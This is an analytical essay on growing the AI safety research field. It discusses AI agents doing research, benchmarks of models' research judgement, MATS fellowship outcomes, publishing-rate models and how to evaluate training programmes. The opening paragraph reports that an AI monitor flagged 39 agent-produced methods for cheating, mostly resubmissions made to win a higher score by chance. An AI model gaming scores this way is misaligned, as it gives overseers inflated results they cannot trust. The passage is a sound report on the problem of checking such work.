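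Research by AI agents also creates a lot of work to check. The agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could have checked by rerunning them. An AI monitor flagged 39 for cheating, mostly because the agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Unless such monitors become very reliable, senior researchers who use agents will spend less time supervising juniors but more time checking results.

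All this depends on having a score to improve, which much safety research lacks, and someone must judge in advance whether a project is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models can make that judgment. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience rated 135 AI-written research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one rater strongly preferred one of the two. Other researchers agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. Baig and colleagues think future models could match the researchers, partly because Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs in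 which the two proposals answered different questions.

Before discussion and filtering, the human researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. If researchers in the field can't agree on which proposals are good, employers may often be wrong when they reject applicants for poor research judgement.

Models do much better when they have a fixed problem and get quick feedback. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models and 24 human experts planned experiments on eight AI development tasks, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran all the code. The best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same results (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). That advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Choosing a project from scratch seems harder. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared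 over 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers that human researchers went on to publish in 2026. The models found the same topics but rarely the same concrete approaches, and expert reviewers marked the AI proposals down most for their chances of success.

For the next year or so, AI agents will probably make the supervision bottleneck worse. They take over work that juniors used to learn from, while experienced people still have to choose the projects and check the results. If models' judgement on open-ended questions starts to improve as fast as their choice of experiments has, the field may not need another generation of supervisors.

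### Shortage of people or shortage of places?

Hiring records could settle much of this argument, because each kind of shortage would leave different traces.

| What is scarce | Time to fill a vacancy | Searches that end without a hire | Qualified applicants per hire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Able candidates | Long | Many | Few |
| Supervisors | Short for junior posts, long for senior ones | Mostly for senior posts | Many for junior posts, few for senior ones |
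| Funded posts | Short | Few | Many at every level |

The reports of dozens of qualified applicants for each research vacancy suggest a shortage of supervisors or funded posts. Kidd, however, says employers have the money but can't find good enough people. Both could be right if "qualified" only means meeting the advertised requirements. The evidence for a shortage of people is clearer in operations and other generalist jobs.

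Vacancy figures would be hard to interpret. An organisation without enough supervisors may never advertise the junior posts it could afford, so those posts would not count as vacancies. A non-profit that takes nine months to find a researcher may be paying too little to compete with AI companies. Employers could get around both problems by recording, at the end of each search, how many rejected finalists they would have hired with funding for another salary, and how many with another supervisor. No organisation in the field seems to have published such figures.

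## Whether more entrants mean more good research

Even if the field could find a supervisor and a salary for every applicant, growth would help only if the newcomers did useful work. McAleese's 2022 post includes a small model of this question. It uses Lotka's law, an old rule of thumb about scientific publishing, which holds that most authors write very little and a few write a great deal:

people who publish X items = C ÷ Xⁿ

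C is the number of people who publish a single item, and n, usually about 2, sets how quickly the number of people falls as the number of items rises. McAleese found that an n of 2.3 fitted the Alignment Forum best, and he set C at 80 for a six-month period. The formula then gives 80 people with one post, 16 with two, six with three, three with four, two with five and one with six. Together they write 158 posts, including 46 by the 12 people with three or more.

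McAleese found that doubling C doubles the total, which the formula guarantees because C multiplies every row. The result depends on the assumption that the newcomers include as many prolific people as the existing group. If they include fewer, and n is 3 for the newcomers, then 80 of them write one post, ten write two, three write three and one writes four, which makes 113 posts. Output rises by 72% instead of 100%, and the number of people with at least three posts rises from 12 to 16 instead of to 24.

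Price's law is less favourable to growth than Lotka's law, which McAleese adopted in its place on a reader's advice. Under Price's law, the square root of the number of contributors produces half the output, which means 20 people in a field of 400 and 28 in a field of 800. If those 28 are individually no more productive than the 20, doubling the field raises output by only 41%.

McAleese acknowledged that posts are a crude measure of progress, but added that even if quality matters more than quantity, a larger field should still contain more talented people. Kidd relies on the same argument in *AI safety undervalues founders*. He points out that most smart people don't work on AI safety, so growth need not lower the average quality of researchers, and he expects more impact overall even if it does. He says grantmakers and advanced programmes can set high standards if many weak candidates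 arrive. His critics doubt that these filters pick the right people.

### Easier problems and weaker researchers

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made the quality objection most bluntly in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He imagined two new graduates, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other, which Wentworth considers an easier topic. He gets small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Over time the field fills up with people like Bob, whether or not their work matters. Wentworth calls this "streetlighting", after the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see.

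He also thought the field recruited the wrong people. In his view, student clubs had mostly brought in ordinary science and engineering undergraduates, while the core problems need roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. He wanted to recruit people at that level and let them form a largely separate community. So he objects more to growth through the existing channels than to growth itself.

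Kidd replied that only about 20% of fellows in the previous four or so MATS programmes were undergraduates. About half were working professionals, and student groups ranked sixth among sources of applicants. He also rejected the example of Alice and Bob, arguing that the known objections to the two approaches don't prove that either is impossible and that Alice may have given up at the first apparent obstacle.

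In the comments on Wentworth's post, Leo Gao argued that most work in any field is poor and that the field can progress anyway. AI capabilities research progressed even though many academics ignored or disliked some of its most important papers when they came out. Wentworth answered that in alignment the most popular work is the poor work, so newcomers copy the wrong examples. He made an exception for interpretability, which he thought might plausibly solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

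The two sides have very little data on ability. In an exchange with Kidd, Wentworth said that MATS's mix of topics suited "relatively-mid researchers", and that fellows at PIBBSS, a smaller programme with more speculative research, seemed more competent. He judged this mainly by how smart people seemed when he talked to them or watched them present. Kidd pointed out that PIBBSS had 12 fellows and MATS had 90, and denied that the popular research areas were easier. Wentworth suggested comparing scores on standardised tests. MATS had a coding test and an aptitude test, but many applicants got full marks, so the scores can't separate good candidates from exceptional ones.

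A similar argument began in late 2025, when Kidd said that MATS's standard had risen with every programme for four years. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and he said that mentors' ratings and coding scores had also risen. One critic thought it obvious that the typical fellow had become worse, and claimed that half of them could hardly explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd disputed this. Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth programmes guessed that quality had fallen slightly, but said the fourth had more very incompetent people as well as more very impressive ones.

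The critic and Kidd were partly measuring different things. Kidd agreed that mentors increasingly wanted people who could carry out machine learning research and cared less about whether they knew the strategic arguments, but he considered this an improvement. Another commenter suggested that the change came about because the first programmes drew on people who had followed AI safety for years, and later programmes had to recruit from outside that group once its members had taken part. Any fast-growing field will have this problem, even if its programmes accept only a small share of applicants.

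### Kidd's answers to critics of rapid growth

By 2023 critics were saying that training programmes were expanding the field too fast. Kidd listed three of their concerns in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023), called them real and important, and answered each.

The first was that programmes produced more researchers than there were jobs. Kidd replied that some fellows create jobs. Three had already started teams or organisations, including Apollo Research. He expected new organisations and funders to enter the field, and thought it important that they hire competent safety researchers early. He also counted fellows who went back to universities or industry as successes if they did more relevant work there or gained skills for later. This standard is reasonable, but it makes the programme's success harder to check, because almost any later career could meet it.

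Critics also worried that naive newcomers would defer to their mentors and stop examining the field's assumptions. A month into the main programme, MATS required each fellow to write a research plan stating which danger the project addressed and how the work would help. It also invited seminar speakers who disagreed with one another, and housed fellows from different research groups together. Several fellows had changed mentors as their interests diverged. These measures encourage independent thought, but Kidd gave no evidence on how well they worked. He has since said that fellows showed little interest in MATS's strategy workshops and reading groups compared with its seminars.

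The remaining concern was that programmes would bring people into AI who would then make AI more powerful. Kidd answered that most fellows were already graduate students in technical subjects and would have worked in AI anyway. MATS paid much less than an industry internship and required applicants to know the basic safety arguments, which put off people who only wanted a career in AI.

He also estimated the trade-off, using his judgement rather than a calculation from data. He thought one more median MATS fellow working on safety was worth five to ten more median capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers worked on things he considered pointless, such as image generation, and because safety had more easy problems left to solve.

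### Fellows who go into capabilities work

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), by utilistrutil, Gil and colleagues, first reported that 7% of the past MATS fellows surveyed worked on AI capabilities, then corrected this to 1%, or one of about 72 people. Kidd explained that the original figure wrongly included two people who had not finished the programme early enough for the report to cover them. Two other people in capabilities work had finished in time but first answered the survey in September 2024, too late for the published statistics. Adding those two gives three of 74, or 4%, but Kidd thought that figure misleading because it leaves out other late respondents.

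A much higher figure appears in a later comment under *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), a post by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. The commenter, writing on behalf of MATS, said that past fellows in safety jobs outnumbered those in capabilities jobs by eight to one. They now thought that one new median safety researcher might offset about 100 capabilities researchers, though one to ten "isn't crazy".

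Losing one MATS fellow in nine to capabilities work could do more harm than Kidd's original ratio suggests. Under that ratio, eight safety researchers offset 40 to 80 median capabilities researchers, but by Kidd's own account the median capabilities researcher does little to advance the most dangerous systems. Someone trained at MATS could well join a leading AI company and work on its main models, and might speed up AI as much as dozens of median researchers. It seems unlikely that the average such fellow does enough harm to make the programme harmful overall, but a few of them could account for most of the damage.

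One person who helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020 reported that the participant they had most obviously influenced left a job outside machine learning a few months later to work on capabilities at OpenAI. The recruiter still guessed that the workshops did more good than harm.

Some critics go further and attribute the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to early efforts to interest people in AI risk. One of them argued that, on this view, the movement has probably done much more harm than good. The grantmaker replied that, by the same reasoning, those efforts should also get credit for the whole movement concerned about catastrophic risks, and she doubted that the world would be safer with neither the companies nor the movement. She also expected any further acceleration to be small, since AI now attracts enormous interest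 and money without the movement's help. That is a good argument about recruiting today, but it doesn't settle whether the early efforts did more harm than good.

### What the programmes have measured

MATS says that 80% of 446 past fellows work in AI safety, but that figure depends heavily on what counts as work. In the 2024 survey, 49% of respondents had a job or internship in alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. An independent researcher may have a large grant or may be living on savings while looking for a job. If the 80% includes independent researchers, the share with jobs could be considerably lower. If the 80% covers the same people as the eight-to-one ratio, around 45 past fellows work on capabilities.

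The 2024 survey also had a response rate of 46%. About 72 people replied, which implies about 157 past fellows, and 56 of them are known to have been working in the field. If none of the others were, the share would be 36%. The true share was probably much higher, but people who had left the field may well have been less likely to answer.

utilistrutil and colleagues also asked what difference MATS had made. Of those who had published, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. "Possibly" is a weak word, and combining the two answers hides how many people were fairly sure. In addition, 10% said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. For *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, mentors judged that 77% of the fellows they assessed could achieve a paper at a top conference, which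 is a forecast by people who had chosen those fellows.

In 2023, Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who were doing work on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, 60% put a programme or organisation that its team funded among their top four influences. University groups came first, with 25%. The survey is decent evidence that these programmes matter to people who stay, but it doesn't show how many others took part and left, or how many of the 329 would have entered the field anyway.

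The only published outside estimate of that last number seems to be for AI Safety Camp, a low-budget programme in which teams of volunteers work on research projects. Sam Holton estimated that 5 to 10% of its participants became AI safety researchers because of the camp, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher. MATS is longer, more selective and more expensive, so its share could be much higher. But the estimate shows that a programme can add far fewer people to the field than the number of its participants who end up there.

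In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 talent programmes, including MATS, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group.

| What the programmes had published | Programmes out of 17 |
| --- | --- |
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
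| The full cost of each successful outcome | 1 |
| The response rate for the survey behind their claims | 2 |
| Caveats alongside the headline figure | 2 |

BlueDot Impact, for example, had raised $35 million and reported that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, without defining the term or giving the number of graduates. The auditor considered MATS one of the most transparent of the 17. Kidd responded that Coefficient Giving had evaluated MATS in detail but never released the results. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how good those evaluations are.

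### Comparing fellows with applicants who just missed out

According to the auditor, a placement may only change who does the work. It makes the field larger only if the person would not have got the job without the programme and the employer would not have hired somebody equally good instead.

For the first test, she proposed regression discontinuity, a method economists often use to study grants and scholarships. Programmes score their applicants and admit those above some line. People just above and just below the line should be about equally able, so a sudden jump in outcomes at the line is probably due to the programme. Her main outcome was whether a person worked full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, which researchers can usually find on LinkedIn. Programmes already have the scores, so they could run this test on past cohorts if they had the applicants' consent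 or another legal basis for using the data.

The largest practical problem is small sample size. Even a simple comparison needs about 170 people on each side of the admission cutoff to detect a rise from 50% to 65% in the share working in AI safety, and nearly 390 on each side to detect a ten-point rise. Most programmes admit a few dozen people at a time, and only those close to the cutoff are useful, so several programmes would have to pool their data over several years. Rejected applicants also often join another fellowship, so a comparison would show how much more MATS helps than the next best option, which may be quite good for a strong applicant.

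The method is also limited to measuring the effect on people near the line. Someone who selects participants for ML4Good, which runs short training courses, said that the best three in a class of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and that the course is mostly for those three. The auditor answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make the most difference to borderline ones. Neither had data, but bringing an exceptional researcher's career forward by a year could easily do more good than finding a borderline candidate a job.

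Kidd, by then chief executive of MATS, objected that extra hires were only part of the aim, and that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. That is a fair reply to a study that measures only who has a job after 18 months, but the same data could show how long each person took to find one.

Other commenters suggested a randomised trial, in which MATS would choose by lottery among its best applicants. Kidd pointed out that mentors choose the fellows, volunteer their time and want only the strongest candidates. He feared a lottery would waste the time of the best mentors, who are scarcer than good fellows. He also said the most important results, such as new organisations and leading roles, usually take 6 to 18 months to appear, which is a long wait if powerful AI may be only a few years away.

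These are sensible objections to a lottery, but they hardly affect a study of past applicants. Nobody would have to accept a different fellow, and more than 18 months have already passed since people applied between 2022 and 2024. The mentors' role complicates the analysis, since each mentor may have a separate ranking and cutoff. In an earlier comment, Kidd wrote that many rejected applicants were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety. If so, MATS has an unusually good comparison group.

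Even a well-run study of this kind would not answer the auditor's second question. Suppose there are 20 equally able applicants and ten jobs. A programme trains ten of the applicants, and employers trust its judgement and hire all ten. The programme's effect looks enormous, because every fellow has a job and no rejected applicant does. But without the programme, employers would have filled the same ten jobs from the same 20 people. The programme may have usefully saved them time in choosing, but it hasn't enlarged the field. To find out how common this is, researchers would have to ask employers whom they would have hired instead.

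New organisations are the clearest exception, because they add jobs. Apollo's founder, Marius Hobbhahn, said that the organisation would not exist without MATS. A few cases like that could justify the programme even if most of its placements only changed who got a job.

### How well anyone can spot a good researcher

Strict selection protects quality only if selectors can recognise promising people early. LawrenceC, a researcher then at the Alignment Research Center, argued in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) that they often can't. The post includes data from an anonymous senior researcher, who listed 60 junior people met before 2021 who were already motivated by AI safety. The researcher rated, on a ten-point scale, how promising each person had seemed when they first met and how promising each seemed when making the list.

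The ratings rose by only 0.05 points on average, but the standard deviation of the change was 1.37 points, which is large given that most ratings were between 5 and 8. The two people with the highest current ratings had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher reconstructed the first impressions from memory, and knowing how people turned out may have made those impressions seem more accurate than they were.

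The correlation between the two sets of ratings depends on how widely each was spread. It would be close to zero if both had a standard deviation of 1 point, about 0.35 at 1.2 points, and nearly 0.6 at 1.5 points.

A correlation of 0.35 would weaken the case for very strict selection. Suppose a programme admits the top 5% of applicants by score and then doubles its intake. If ability and scores follow a normal distribution, the second 5% will be only about a fifth of a standard deviation less able, on average, than the first. MATS should predict ability better, since its applicants take tests and mentors see examples of their work, whereas the senior researcher was judging from a meeting. Still, many of the applicants it rejects are probably as good as many it admits.

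LawrenceC's post also gives examples of people a strict filter would have screened out. Beth Barnes, who ran the evaluations project that later became METR, had been close to losing her job twice and thought she had probably failed the usual admission standard for a machine learning bootcamp. These examples include only people who kept going and succeeded, so they don't show how often rejections are mistaken.

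The ML4Good selector, by contrast, could not recall anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted ending up in the top tenth. But even if the ratings were worthless, the lowest-rated person in a class of 15 would finish first only about once in 15 classes, so this is weaker evidence for the ratings than it may seem. Programmes could test their admission scores by comparing them with what fellows did later. If the scores predict little, admitting more people would lower quality only slightly, provided there were enough mentors to supervise them.
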